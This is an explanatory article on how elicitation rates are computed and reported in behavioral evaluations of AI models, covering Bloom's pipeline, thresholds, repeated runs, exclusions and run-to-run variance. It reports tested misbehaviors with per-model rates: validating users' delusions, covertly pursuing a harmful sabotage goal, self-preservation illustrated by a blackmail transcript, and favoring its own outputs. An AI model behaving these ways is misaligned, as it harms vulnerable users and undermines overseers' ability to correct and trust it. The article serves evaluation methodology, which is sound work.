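# Elicitation rate in behavioral evaluations of AI models: what it measures, how much it varies between runs, and how to report it across models

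## What an elicitation rate is and how one is produced

An elicitation rate is the share of test conversations in which an AI model shows a behavior the testers chose beforehand, such as encouraging a user's delusions or resisting shutdown. Researchers use it to measure a model's tendencies rather than its skills. The term came into common use in December 2025, when Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released Bloom, an open-source tool that generates test conversations and scores them automatically. Anthropic published rates for 16 models alongside the tool.

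*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), the technical report on the tool of the same name, describes a test for delusional sycophancy, which it defines as when an AI "mirrors or validates and exacerbates a user's fantastical or psychotic beliefs". In its example, a user believes that he can communicate with his pet by telepathy. An AI model called the evaluator plays the user, and the model under test, called the target model, replies. The conversation runs for five turns, each made up of one user message and one reply. A good reply would bring the user back to reality and remind him that science doesn't support telepathy with pets. Suppose that the target model instead asks what the pet has been telling him, and by the fifth turn suggests exercises for a clearer signal. A judge, usually also an AI model, then reads the whole transcript and scores how strongly it shows the behavior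 on a scale from 1 to 10, say 9. The complete interaction is called a rollout, and the 9 is its behavior presence score.

A single rollout is an anecdote. For a rate, the tester runs a whole set of them, a suite, and counts:

elicitation rate = (1/n) × (number of rollouts with a behavior presence score of at least 7)

where n is the number of rollouts in the suite. If ten rollouts score 2, 8, 1, 7, 3, 6, 9, 1, 4 and 2, three of them reach 7 and the rate is 3/10 = 0.30. The rollout with a 6 counts for as little as the ones with a 1. Bloom can also report the average score, here 4.3, which keeps that information but no longer answers the question of how often the behavior was clearly there. The 7 is the threshold of Bloom's published results; a threshold of 6 would turn the same ten scores into a rate of 0.40.

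### The four stages

The user gives Bloom a description of the behavior and, optionally, a few example transcripts. In the first stage, called understanding, a model reads these and writes a longer account of how the behavior can appear, why it matters, and what happens in each example. Bloom passes this account to the later stages as context, partly to keep their models on topic and partly to keep them from refusing the work as harmful.

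In the next stage, ideation, a model turns the account into scenarios, which are written descriptions of single test situations. Each scenario sets out the circumstances, the simulated user, the target model's system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before the conversation starts), the environment and an example of how the behavior might appear. The person running Bloom decides how much the scenarios should differ. At a diversity setting of 0.2, a suite of 50 consists of ten distinct scenarios plus four slightly altered versions of each, so it is much less varied than a suite of 50 distinct scenarios.

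The target model first takes part in the third stage, rollout. The evaluator writes the system prompt and opening message from the scenario, then plays the user. If the test involves tools, the evaluator also makes up their output, without using real files or servers. It adapts to what the target model does and stops at the maximum number of turns or when it concludes that the behavior has appeared. In tests of self-preferential bias (a model favoring itself when it should be neutral) with a limit of 25 turns, Gupta and colleagues found that the evaluator had ended 45% of the runs early because it claimed success prematurely. This stage yields one transcript per scenario.

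In the last stage, judgment, the judge gives each transcript a behavior presence score, along with scores for side qualities such as how realistic the scenario was and how hard the evaluator had to push. Another model, the meta-judge, reads the scores and summaries for the whole suite and writes a report on it. The meta-judge does not affect the elicitation rate, which is a count over the judge's scores.

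In Bloom, the user can assign a different model to each stage. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, a later reimplementation, defines four roles: a scenarios model for the first two stages, an auditor that runs the conversation (as Bloom's evaluator does in that stage), the target and the judge. Its ideation stage also writes a scoring guide for the judge, specific to the behavior, with descriptions for scores of 1–2, 3–4, 5–7 and 8–10. Petri Bloom saves the scenarios as text files, which the user can edit and keep, and a second evaluation from the same folder uses identical scenarios. Bloom by default writes new scenarios in every run. If two testers both report "three repeated suites", one may therefore have run the same scenarios three times while the other ran a new set each time.

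### The seed configuration

The user makes all their decisions in one file, the seed configuration. It contains the behavior description, the examples, the model for each stage, the reasoning effort, the conversation length, and whether there are tools. The file can be very short. For example, Petri Bloom's built-in test for emotional bonding consists of two settings (ten scenarios, conversation without tools) and two sentences about an assistant that secretly wants the user to become attached to it.

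Two runs from the same Bloom seed file produce different scenarios and different conversations. The name "seed" is therefore a little misleading to programmers, for whom a random seed makes a computation come out the same every time. Gupta and colleagues make the weaker claim that the runs measure the same underlying behavior and give comparable results.

They also ask that anyone who quotes a Bloom rate cite the seed configuration with it. Readers can see what an ordinary benchmark tested from its list of questions. Bloom has no such list, so the seed configuration is the only stable description of the test, and its contents can change the result considerably. In one experiment, Gupta and colleagues gave the same scenarios to four different evaluators and kept the judge fixed. One of the target models was instructed to become increasingly peppy as a conversation went on. With most evaluators,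 this model's average score was about 6 points higher than its ordinary counterpart's, but with GPT-5 as evaluator the gap was about 1 point. A reader who saw only the GPT-5 result would think that the instructions had barely worked. To make an exact repetition possible, the tester has to publish the scenarios as well as the seed configuration.

### The benchmark of December 2025

The rates that Anthropic released with Bloom cover four behaviors, each with its own configuration:

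- Delusional sycophancy: five-turn conversations, with two real cases of health-related sycophancy as examples and no reasoning allowed for the target model.
- Instructed long-horizon sabotage: more than 15 turns with simulated tools and no user. The system prompt tells the target model to pursue a harmful side goal covertly while it does its main task.
- Self-preservation: five turns in a simulated environment without a user, low reasoning effort, and one blackmail transcript as the example.
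- Self-preferential bias: a single turn in which the target model has to pick the best of several options, one of them supposedly its own.

Gupta and colleagues generated three suites of 100 rollouts for each pair of target model and behavior. With 16 models and four behaviors, that makes 192 suites, or 19,200 rollouts. Claude Opus 4.1 was used in every stage, as evaluator and as judge, and was also one of the target models. The error bars in the chart show one standard deviation across the three suites.

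The number of models is uncertain, but 16 is better supported than 17. Anthropic gives 16 in its text and in the chart's caption, as do Gupta and colleagues, but Anthropic's written description of the chart gives 17. That description names only ten models individually, so it can't be used to check the count. The values below come from the same description, and a dash marks a value it does not give.

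| Target model | Delusional sycophancy | Instructed sabotage | Self-preservation | Self-preferential bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | – | – | 0.85 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | – | – | 0.82 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.88 | – | 0.87 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | – | 0.07 | 0.07 | – |
| Most GPT models (range) | 0.09–0.52 | 0.12–0.49 | 0.15–0.67 | 0.53–0.61 |

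DeepSeek V3 had the highest or near-highest rates on most behaviors, from 0.70 to 0.91. Kimi K2 Thinking had a rate of 0.02 on sycophancy and between 0.42 and 0.74 on the rest. Anthropic published all of these rates in December 2025, and they may not hold for a developer's later models, given the drop from 0.87 to 0.07 between two Gemini versions.

A model with no bias may not score zero in the last column, which measures self-preferential bias. In a separate study of this bias, Gupta and colleagues counted every choice of the model's own option as bias, whatever reason the model gave. Under that rule, a target model with no preference, choosing at random, would score 0.25 with four options and 0.50 with two. If the judge applied the same rule in the benchmark, 0.43 is much closer to neutral here than it would be for sycophancy.

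### What the rate does not measure

The 0.88 for Gemini 2.5 Pro comes from scenarios that the ideation model designed to bring the behavior out, in which the evaluator then kept trying to bring it out. Nobody knows how common such situations are in ordinary use, so the figure does not mean that the model encouraged 88% of the deluded users who wrote to it. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they have no ground truth for how prevalent any behavior is in the models they test, but they could check whether the rate goes up when the behavior is certainly there. They took ten odd behaviors, instructed a model to show each one, and compared it with the same model without the instructions, in three suites of 50 rollouts each. The rates separated the two versions for nine of the ten behaviors. For a habit of defending the dignity of inanimate objects, the rate was near 0 without the instructions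 and around 0.70 with them. The exception was self-promotion, and the transcripts showed that the uninstructed model promoted itself about as much as the instructed one. This is decent evidence that a higher rate reflects more of the behavior, but it gives no way to convert a rate into a frequency among real users.

Elicitation also has an older meaning in AI testing. In the UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, "capability elicitation" means running experiments to bring out a trained model's latent abilities, for instance by improving the prompts, giving it access to a command line, or picking the best of several answers. METR (2024), an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, described the goal as a score for everything a model could do after plausible further enhancement. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound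 risk?* distinguishes capabilities, which are skills, from propensities, and an elicitation rate measures a propensity. A capability tester who tries harder gets closer to the limit of what the model can do, whereas a more insistent evaluator in Bloom produces a different set of situations, and the resulting rate is no more accurate than the earlier one.

Instructed sabotage does not fit well here. Gupta and colleagues write that this test concerns the model's ability to carry out the side goal, not its motivation, though elsewhere they speak of ability and willingness together. A rate of 0.00 could come from a model that refuses or from one that tries and fails, and readers cannot tell which from the rate alone.

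A third quantity has nearly the same name. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define the elicitation probability of a single query x:

p(x) = the probability that an output sampled in response to x shows the behavior

To estimate it, one sends the same query many times and counts. An elicitation rate instead runs each of many scenarios, typically once. If the judge made no mistakes, the rate would on average equal the mean of p(x) over the scenarios, with a scenario in the place of a query. The mean hides a lot. Take one suite in which 10 of 100 scenarios always bring out the behavior and the other 90 never do, and another in which every scenario brings it out one time in ten. Both have an expected rate of 0.10. Jones and colleagues also use a "behavior frequency", the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some cutoff. With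 a cutoff of 0.5, that figure is 0.10 for the first suite and 0 for the second. (Their cutoff applies to a probability, Bloom's to a judge's score.)

They are mainly interested in rare behaviors at large scale, which a few hundred rollouts can easily miss. If every query has an elicitation probability of 0.001, the probability of seeing no case in 300 independent trials is 0.999^300, or about 74%. Over 10,000 queries, the probability of at least one case is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or more than 99.99%.

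The measure most similar to the elicitation rate is the attack success rate, the fraction of attempts to make an AI system misbehave that a judge counts as successful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the judge as a function that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. Bloom's judge with a threshold of 7 is such a function. An attack typically asks for something forbidden, while a self-preservation scenario may ask for nothing improper. The counting can also differ, because some attack studies count a set of attempts as a success if any one of them succeeds. If each attempt has an independent 0.1 chance of success, the rate for sets of ten attempts is 1 − 0.9^10 = 0.65, compared with 0.10 when each rollout is counted separately.

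Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate, computed from particular trials, as an estimate of the quantity it is meant to capture, called the estimand. Stating the estimand requires specifying the population of cases, the test conditions and what counts as success. The definition of success is separate from the judge, which they regard as an often highly imperfect stand-in for it. The same framework fits Bloom, where the estimand is the probability that a new rollout, on a new scenario from the same seed configuration, would show the behavior according to a judge that makes no errors. A precise definition can still be a poor one. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that one could define unsafe output as any response containing the word "hibiscus".

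### Proportions, standard errors and intervals

Even with a faultless judge, a rate from 100 rollouts would differ by chance from the true rate it estimates. For example, suppose a bent coin lands heads with probability 0.30, but nobody knows this. Someone tosses it 100 times, gets 25 heads, and reports a proportion of 0.25. Two more batches of 100 tosses give 0.31 and 0.34, so the mean of the three proportions is 0.30.

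The standard deviation measures how far the batches spread around that mean. The deviations are −0.05, 0.01 and 0.04, and their squares add up to 0.0042. Dividing by one less than the number of batches gives 0.0021, and the square root of that is 0.046. Bloom's error bars use the same calculation with three suites in place of three batches.

A standard error is the spread that an estimate would have if one repeated the whole study many times. For a proportion p from n independent trials, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives it as

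standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

often called the binomial standard error. With p = 0.30 and n = 100 this is √(0.21/100) = 0.046. It matches the standard deviation of the three batches because the numbers here fit by design; three real batches can easily spread half as much or twice as much. The mean of all three batches rests on 300 tosses, so its standard error is smaller: √(0.21/300) = 0.026, which is also 0.046/√3. To halve a standard error one needs four times as many tosses.

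A 95% interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. For the 300 tosses, that is 0.30 ± 0.052, or roughly 0.25 to 0.35. The 95% means that if many people each tossed the coin 300 times and computed an interval this way, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true probability. Miller applies this to AI evaluations by treating the test questions as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of questions. For Bloom, the corresponding population is all the scenarios that the seed configuration could produce.

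The formula assumes independent trials, but ten scenarios with four near-copies each are not independent. It also works poorly for rates near 0 or 1. For a rate of exactly 0, it gives a standard error of 0, which wrongly implies certainty. A common rule for that case puts the 95% interval between 0 and about 3/n. Claude Opus 4.5 has two rates reported as 0.00, each from 300 rollouts. If there were no positive rollouts, the upper end of each interval would be about 0.01. However, a single positive rollout in 300 gives a rate of 0.003, which also rounds to 0.00.

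## Choosing the threshold, the unit and the exclusions

The intervals above take the number of positive rollouts as given, but that number depends on what the tester decided to count. Changing the threshold, the way repeated runs are combined or the rule for discarding failed runs can produce a very different rate from the same transcripts. More rollouts don't solve this, because most of these choices change which quantity the rate estimates.

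### The threshold

Two target models can have the same average behavior presence score but different elicitation rates. For example, model A might score 1 in six of its ten rollouts and 10 in the other four, while model B scores 4 in four rollouts and 5 in six. Both average 4.6, but at a threshold of 7 model A has a rate of 0.40 and model B a rate of 0. If the behavior is delusional sycophancy, A fully joins in with the delusions of four users out of ten, while B is somewhat too accommodating with everyone.

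The threshold can also reverse a ranking. Suppose that two other models have 100 rollouts each:

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts with a score of 2 | 55 | 70 |
| Rollouts with a score of 6 | 20 | 5 |
| Rollouts with a score of 7 | 15 | 5 |
| Rollouts with a score of 9 | 10 | 20 |
| Rate at a threshold of 6 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Rate at a threshold of 7 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Rate at a threshold of 8 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

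Model C has a higher elicitation rate than model D at a threshold of 6, the same rate at 7, and a lower rate at 8. This is because C more often shows a moderate form of the behavior, while D more often shows a strong form. The tester has to decide which form is the concern, preferably before seeing any scores.

Reporting the average score avoids the need to choose a threshold. The average equals the sum of the rates at all ten thresholds from 1 to 10, which is 1 + 1 + 4 × 0.45 + 0.25 + 2 × 0.10 + 0 = 4.25 for model C and 3.85 for model D. A rollout that moves from 1 to 2 therefore raises the average as much as one that moves from 6 to 7, although the first change may be trivial and the second may turn a doubtful case into a clear one. The rate is unaffected by changes that stay below the threshold. Readers could distinguish A from B using both figures, but reporting the number of rollouts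 at each score is better still, because readers can then compute the rate at any threshold.

Some newer work reports averages that look like rates. *Improving audit realism with inference time compute* uses (x − 1)/9 to convert judges' scores for how openly a model mentions being tested from a 1–10 scale to a 0–1 scale. Models A and B would both average 0.40 on the new scale. For A this equals the elicitation rate, because all its scores are 1 or 10, but B's rate is 0. *BLOOM-WILT*, which builds on Bloom, reports average behavior presence as a percentage. One of its values is 51%, which doesn't necessarily mean that 51% of the rollouts showed the behavior.

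Bloom's threshold of 7 fits the groups that Gupta and colleagues used when they compared the judge with human scorers: 1–3 for low, 4–6 for medium and 7–10 for high. It doesn't fit Petri Bloom, whose scoring guide has one description for all scores from 5 to 7. Suppose the judge places 30 of 100 rollouts in that band and 10 in the band above. With a threshold of 7, the rate is 0.10 if the judge gives all 30 a 6 and 0.40 if it gives them all a 7, and the guide's descriptions don't distinguish between those scores. A threshold of 8 gives 0.10 in both cases, and a threshold of 5 gives 0.40, so either is better than 7. Alternatively, the tester can edit the guide so that one band starts at 7.

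If the user regenerates the scenarios from scratch, Petri Bloom also produces a new guide, and a score of 7 may mean something slightly different. Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* recommends keeping the guide fixed throughout a comparison and, if it has to change, rerunning every side with the new version.

Petri Bloom doesn't report an elicitation rate by default. It uses the judge from Petri, the auditing tool it is built on. Meridian Labs' reference documentation for Petri, *inspect_petri*, lists the judge's metrics as the mean and its standard error, so users who want a rate have to add it themselves. Both tools run on Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* includes example code for a metric called pass_rate, the share of scores at or above a threshold. The default threshold is 0.5, which suits scores between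 0 and 1. With scores from 1 to 10, every rollout would pass, so users have to set the threshold explicitly.

### Several runs of one scenario

A tester may run each scenario several times to see how consistently it brings out the behavior. Suppose that five runs of one scenario score 9, 9, 3, 3 and 3. The scenario then contributes one of three values to the rate:

- 0.4, if the tester applies the threshold to each run and averages the results
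- 0, if the tester averages the scores first, because 5.4 is below 7
- 1, if the tester takes the highest score, 9

Only the 0.4 estimates the probability that a single new rollout shows the behavior. Averaging the scores first can also raise the result. Scores of 9, 9, 9, 9 and 3 average 7.8, so that scenario would contribute 1 instead of 0.8. This only distorts scenarios with mixed results, but those do occur. When Gupta and colleagues ran 50 scenarios five times each, some consistently brought out the behavior and some consistently did not, while those with mid-range averages could show it in one run and not in another. Averaging within each scenario first does not change the overall average score if every scenario has the same number of runs.

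By default, Inspect combines the repeated runs of each scenario before it computes a metric over the scenarios, as UK AISI's *Best Practices for Evaluations* explains. It calls the runs "epochs" and the rule that combines them a "reducer". The default reducer is the mean, in Petri Bloom as well, and Meridian Labs' *Evaluation* lists the median, the mode (the most common score) and the maximum as alternatives. Someone who adds pass_rate to Petri Bloom with a threshold of 7 and asks for five epochs would therefore get 0 for the scenario with two 9s and three 3s, and would also get 0 with the median or the mode. To get 0.4, the user can declare that the metric needs "unreduced" scores, an option UK AISI provides, or switch the reducer off.

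Taking the maximum answers a different question: does the behavior appear at least once in K tries? If each try independently has a probability p of showing it, the probability that none of them does is (1 − p)^K, so

probability of at least one success in K tries = 1 − (1 − p)^K

If each try has a 0.05 chance of success, the chance of at least one success against the same model is 0.05 for one try, 0.40 for ten and 0.92 for fifty. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison of two attack methods with success rates of 0.89 and 0.31. The original study generated 392 responses per request with the first method and, in effect, counted a success if any of them succeeded, but generated only one response per request with the second. With 392 tries, a request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once, so the two rates can't show which method works better.

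An average p isn't enough to convert between the two kinds of rate with the formula. The two suites compared in the previous section both have an expected single-run rate of 0.10. With ten tries per scenario, the suite in which a tenth of the scenarios always bring out the behavior stays at 0.10, while the suite in which every scenario brings it out one time in ten rises to 0.65. Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar pattern in an experiment with 100 requests. The single-try rate stayed near 0.2 under most of the sampling settings they used, but the rate of at least one success in 49 tries varied considerably, because some settings gave a small chance of success to requests that had almost none under other settings.

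A rate for K tries is still useful if one failure is enough to do the damage, or if users can keep asking until they get the answer they want. The tester then has to state K next to the rate. K can be easy to miss, because a single rollout may contain several tries, and their number can differ between target models. Petri lets the evaluator return to an earlier point in a conversation and try something else, and according to Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results*, the judge reads all the branches, including the abandoned ones. This backtracking is on by default in Petri and off in Petri Bloom.

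### When a rollout stops

When Bloom's evaluator ends a conversation prematurely, as it did in 45% of the 25-turn runs, it cuts off turns in which the behavior might still have appeared. Suppose the evaluator stops 45 of 100 conversations too early, the judge scores all 45 below 7, and 22 of the other 55 reach 7. The elicitation rate is 22/100 = 0.22, but excluding the 45 would raise it to 22/55 = 0.40. If every conversation had run to its limit, the rate could have been anywhere from 0.22, if none of the 45 had shown the behavior, to 67/100 = 0.67, if all of them had.

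A correct decision to stop can also affect the rate, by raising it. Gupta and colleagues found that self-preferential bias tended to appear less often in conversations of more than one turn, because the target model could take back its first, biased answer. If the evaluator stops right after that answer, the transcript the judge scores won't include any correction. This matters less for behavior that can't be undone, such as sending a blackmail message. The general effect of conversation length isn't very clear from their experiments, since they also describe the results for Claude Sonnet 4 as leveling off after two turns.

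The simplest remedy is to fix the number of turns, though some conversations will then continue pointlessly. Otherwise, the tester should record each conversation's length and why it ended, as UK AISI recommends for evaluations generally. The share of early stops that the judge scores below 7 roughly indicates how often the evaluator was wrong, though some of those scores may be the judge's errors. The report should also state the turn limit. The default is 15 in Petri Bloom and 30 in Petri, so moving the same scenarios from one tool to the other changes the test unless the tester resets the limit.

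### Failed runs

Whether a failed run stays in the denominator should depend on what failed. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* says that Inspect, by default, scores a refusal or empty answer from the model under test as 0 and keeps it in the denominator. Inspect drops the run if the scoring code crashes or if it can't find a verdict in the judge's output. In UK AISI's example, a test with one correct answer, one incorrect answer, one scoring error and one unreadable verdict has a result of 1/2. If the run with the scoring error had instead crashed partway through, and the user had told Inspect to score unfinished runs, it could have counted as incorrect, making the result 1/3.

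For an elicitation rate, a refusal by the target model counts as a rollout without the behavior. If the evaluator refuses, for example by declining to play a deluded user, the target model never faces the situation, but the judge can still score the transcript, probably with a 1. Inspect's rules for errors don't remove the run because nothing has crashed, so the rate comes out too low. Petri's standard judge has separate scores for an evaluator that failed to set up a coherent scenario and for a conversation that went in circles. Meridian Labs advises users to check these scores first and to drop or repeat the failed runs. By default, Petri Bloom's judge scores only the behavior, the realism of the scenario and the target model's awareness of being tested, so its users have to add a score for evaluator failure or look for refusals themselves.

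The effect on the rate depends on how many runs the tester removes and how many of them were positive. Here is a suite of 100 planned rollouts in which 24 reached the threshold:

| Rollouts in the denominator | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All planned rollouts | 24/100 | 0.24 |
| Without 4 that crashed | 24/96 | 0.25 |
| Also without 6 evaluator refusals | 24/90 | 0.27 |
| Also without 15 unrealistic or invalid rollouts, 3 of them positive | 21/75 | 0.28 |

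The differences are small because the evaluator refused only six times. With 40 refusals and the same 24 positive rollouts, the rate would be 24/56 = 0.43 if crashes and refusals were excluded, compared with 0.25 if only crashes were.

Repeating failed runs keeps the suite at its planned size but can introduce bias. A tester who checks only the low-scoring transcripts for evaluator failure, and repeats the runs that look bad, will raise the rate, because equally flawed transcripts with high scores stay in. The rule for repeating a run has to apply to every transcript, regardless of its behavior presence score. Crashes may not be random. If both crashes and the behavior occur mostly in long conversations, dropping the crashed runs lowers the rate.

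Missing verdicts are easy to overlook when each scenario is run several times. With Inspect's default reducer, a scenario with one successful run and one unreadable verdict gets a score of 1.0. UK AISI notes that the summary then lists one scored scenario and no unscored ones. The tester therefore needs to count missing verdicts run by run, before Inspect combines the scores.

### Unrealistic and invalid rollouts

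Removing rollouts that the judge considers unrealistic or invalid is harder to justify than removing crashes, because the target model did respond and the judge did score the response. Gupta and colleagues tried this with 150 two-turn rollouts that tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for self-preferential bias. The judge also scored each transcript for how unrealistic it was, how invalid it was as a test, and how much the target model showed awareness of being tested. Higher scores on each went with lower bias scores. Removing the transcripts that scored 7 or more on these qualities raised the elicitation rate slightly.

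That increase may have occurred because the removed scenarios gave the target model no real opportunity to favor itself, in which case the filtered rate is the better estimate. But the judge scored these qualities after reading the whole conversation, and it may be more likely to call a test invalid when nothing happened in it. The filter would then remove rollouts partly because the target model behaved well, and the rate would rise even if the scenarios were fine. The correlation alone can't separate these explanations. A person could check by rating the scenarios without seeing the target model's replies.

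The tester should report both the unfiltered and the filtered rate, along with the number of rollouts the filter removed for each target model. The unfiltered rate includes every rollout the seed configuration produced, while the filtered rate includes only the ones the judge accepted, a subset that may differ between target models. If the two rates are close, readers don't need to decide whether the filter was justified.

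Bloom's judge scored how unrealistic a rollout was, whereas Petri and Petri Bloom score how realistic it is. Anyone who copies Bloom's filter into Petri Bloom therefore has to reverse the scale, because a rule that removes every rollout scoring 7 or above would remove the most realistic ones.

Petri and Petri Bloom also offer a realism filter that works during the conversation. A model rates the realism of each of the evaluator's actions from 0 to 1 before it takes effect and rejects those below a threshold, set to 0.6 by default. The filter doesn't discard finished rollouts, so it can't exclude one for how the target model behaved, although the evaluator's later messages still depend on the target's earlier replies. The filter is off by default. A suite run with it gives only a filtered rate, so the tester needs to run a second suite without it to measure how much the filter changed the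 rate.

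## Where the variation between runs comes from

Two suites from the same seed configuration rarely have exactly the same elicitation rate, even under identical counting rules. Comparing a suite run with a filter to one run without it therefore shows the filter's effect only if the tester knows how much the two rates would differ anyway. The size of that difference depends on which parts of the process are redone for the second suite rather than reused from the first.

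### From the scenario to the score

Runs first differ when the ideation model writes the scenarios. For delusional sycophancy, one batch can contain many users in obvious distress, while the next has more users with harmless eccentric beliefs. Examples in the seed configuration may make the scenarios more alike, since Gupta and colleagues found some evidence that results varied less as they added examples.

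Because the evaluator responds to what the target model writes, a small difference in the first reply can send two rollouts of the same scenario in different directions. The choice of evaluator probably matters more when the evaluator makes more of the decisions. *TurnFlow* (2026) tests how well models keep track of a simulated user's state. Replacing the model behind the simulated user changed no target model's pass rate by more than four percentage points over the same 100 scenarios. Fixed rules determined what the user did next, and the model behind the user only interpreted the target's replies and worded the user's messages. Bloom's evaluator also decides what to do next, which may be why changing it had the much larger effects described earlier.

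The target model picks its words partly at random, so it can refuse in one rollout and comply in the next. The judge may give the same transcript a 6 once and a 7 another time. Technical causes include timeouts, retry rules and tool errors (*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, 2025).

Other influences affect every rollout in a suite. Bloom's ideation model bases all of a suite's scenarios on one understanding text, so if that text focuses on medical delusions, the whole suite may too. A provider may also update the target model between suites. These effects don't average out as the suite grows, so they need separate treatment.

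### New scenarios and repeated scenarios

Let θ be the probability that a new rollout of a given scenario reaches the threshold. It corresponds to the elicitation probability that Jones and colleagues define for a query. The average of θ over all the scenarios that the seed configuration could produce is p. The variance of a single yes/no result then splits into two parts:

p(1 − p) = mean of θ(1 − θ) + variance of θ

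The mean of θ(1 − θ) is p minus the mean of θ², and the variance of θ is the mean of θ² minus p², so the two add up to p(1 − p). The first term covers everything that can change when the same scenario runs again, including the evaluator's moves, the target model's answers and the judge's score. The second covers differences between scenarios.

Suppose that half of the possible scenarios have θ = 0.9 and the other half have θ = 0.1, so that p = 0.5. The first part is 0.09 for both kinds of scenario. The second is 0.4² = 0.16, because every θ is 0.4 away from the mean. Together they make 0.25, as they should. For suites of 100 rollouts, one per scenario, the standard deviation across suites is:

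- √(0.25/100) = 0.05 if every suite has new, independently drawn scenarios
- √(0.09/100) = 0.03 if every suite reruns the same scenarios

The smaller figure measures only how much the result varies between reruns of those 100 scenarios. If the first suite happened to get 58 scenarios with θ = 0.9 and 42 with θ = 0.1, its expected rate is 0.58 × 0.9 + 0.42 × 0.1 = 0.56. Results will cluster around 0.56 no matter how many times the tester reruns the suite, so the tester can't learn from them that the average over all possible scenarios is 0.50.

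*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls the variation between a model's answers to the same question prediction noise, and the variation from the choice of questions data noise. It criticizes error bars computed only from reruns of the same questions, but accepts them where only those questions matter, as in a driving test with published questions. An elicitation rate is usually meant to describe a model's behavior beyond the scenarios in the suite, so its error bars need to include both kinds of noise.

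The gap between the two standard deviations can be large. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports that a small coding agent attempted 128 tasks four times each in each of two sessions. It succeeded in 103 of 512 attempts in one session and 97 in the other. It never solved 83 of the tasks and always solved 10, so only the other 35 could make the totals differ. The estimated standard deviation of a session's success rate on the same tasks was 1.01 percentage points.

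The published numbers also give an estimate of how much the success rate would vary between sessions that use new tasks. The overall success rate was 0.195, so the total variance is 0.195 × 0.805 = 0.157. The standard deviation of 1.01 points implies that about 0.053 of this comes from variation within tasks, leaving 0.104 for differences between them. If the 128 tasks were a random sample from many similar ones, a session on 128 new tasks would have a standard deviation of √(0.104/128 + 0.053/512) = 0.030, or 3 points, which is three times the standard deviation for repeating the same tasks.

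Lowering the target model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks its words, doesn't necessarily reduce the total noise in the elicitation rate. When Wang compared pairs of models on a code-reasoning test, data noise was larger than prediction noise at a temperature of 0.2 and smaller at 0.8, but the total stayed about the same. At a low temperature, the rate would therefore vary less between reruns of the same scenarios, but it might be no better as an estimate for new scenarios.

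Running each scenario once isn't enough to estimate the split. If 50 of 100 rollouts reach the threshold, every θ might be 0.5, or half might be 0 and half 1. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes the same point about tests scored by AI judges, and uses three runs per case for this reason. If a scenario reaches the threshold in k of K runs, k(K − k)/(K(K − 1)) estimates its θ(1 − θ). With two positives in five runs, the estimate is 6/20 = 0.30. Averaging these estimates over all scenarios gives the first part of the split.

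Wang shows that the variance between runs can be estimated far more precisely from individual questions than by the more obvious method of computing the rate of each complete run and taking the variance of those rates. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, where every answer was a coin toss, the estimate based on the five run rates had about 500 times the variance of the one based on individual questions.

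The split also shows that near-copies of scenarios increase the variation between runs. If a Bloom suite of 50 rollouts consists of ten scenarios in five versions each, and all five versions of a scenario share the same θ, the differences between scenarios average out over only ten cases. With the same half-and-half mixture as before, the standard deviation is √(0.16/10 + 0.09/50) = 0.13, compared with √(0.25/50) = 0.07 for 50 distinct scenarios.

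### Shifts shared by a whole suite

Now suppose that each suite has its own underlying probability, which varies around p with a standard deviation τ. The cause might be the understanding text, the batch of ideas or a new version of a model. By the same reasoning as before, with suites in place of scenarios, the average variance of a single result within a suite is p(1 − p) − τ². Dividing this by n and adding the variance between suites gives:

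variance of a suite's rate = (p(1 − p) − τ²)/n + τ²

With p = 0.5, n = 100 and τ = 0.05, this is 0.2475/100 + 0.0025 = 0.0050, and the standard deviation is 0.07. Only the first term shrinks as the suite grows:

| Rollouts per suite | Binomial standard error | Standard deviation with τ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.071 |
| 400 | 0.025 | 0.056 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.052 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.050 |

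Adding rollouts to a single suite cannot bring the standard deviation of its rate below 0.05. Spreading the rollouts over more suites reduces the standard deviation further. With 400 rollouts in total, it is 0.056 for one suite and 0.035 for the mean of four separately generated suites of 100.

Anyone who relies on the binomial standard error alone therefore becomes more overconfident as the suite grows. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found the same effect in data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of model answers. Simple 95% intervals, which did not account for the choice of judge or the wording of its prompt, contained the right value less often as n increased.

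Gupta and colleagues do not estimate τ for Bloom, so its size is unclear. One of their results suggests how rates could shift from suite to suite. Without example transcripts, Claude Opus 4.1 as evaluator tended to produce a different type of scenario for self-preferential bias, which elicited the behavior less reliably. The change in that experiment came from the configuration, but rates would also shift under a single configuration if the ideation model mostly produced one type of scenario in some suites and the other type in others.

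Writing scenarios in a batch can also make rates vary less between runs than the binomial formula predicts. A model asked to write 100 different scenarios may cover the main types fairly evenly, so that the mix changes little from one suite to the next. If every suite in the earlier example had exactly 50 scenarios of each kind, the standard deviation would be 0.03 even with new scenarios every time.

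Some influences stay the same in every suite and so never show up in the standard deviation. A lenient judge, for instance, raises all the rates. The table lists which sources can contribute to the spread, depending on how the tester repeats the suite:

| Source | Same scenarios rerun | New scenarios, same configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between scenarios | No | Yes |
| The evaluator's and target model's choices during a rollout | Yes | Yes |
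| Chance in the judge's scoring | Yes | Yes |
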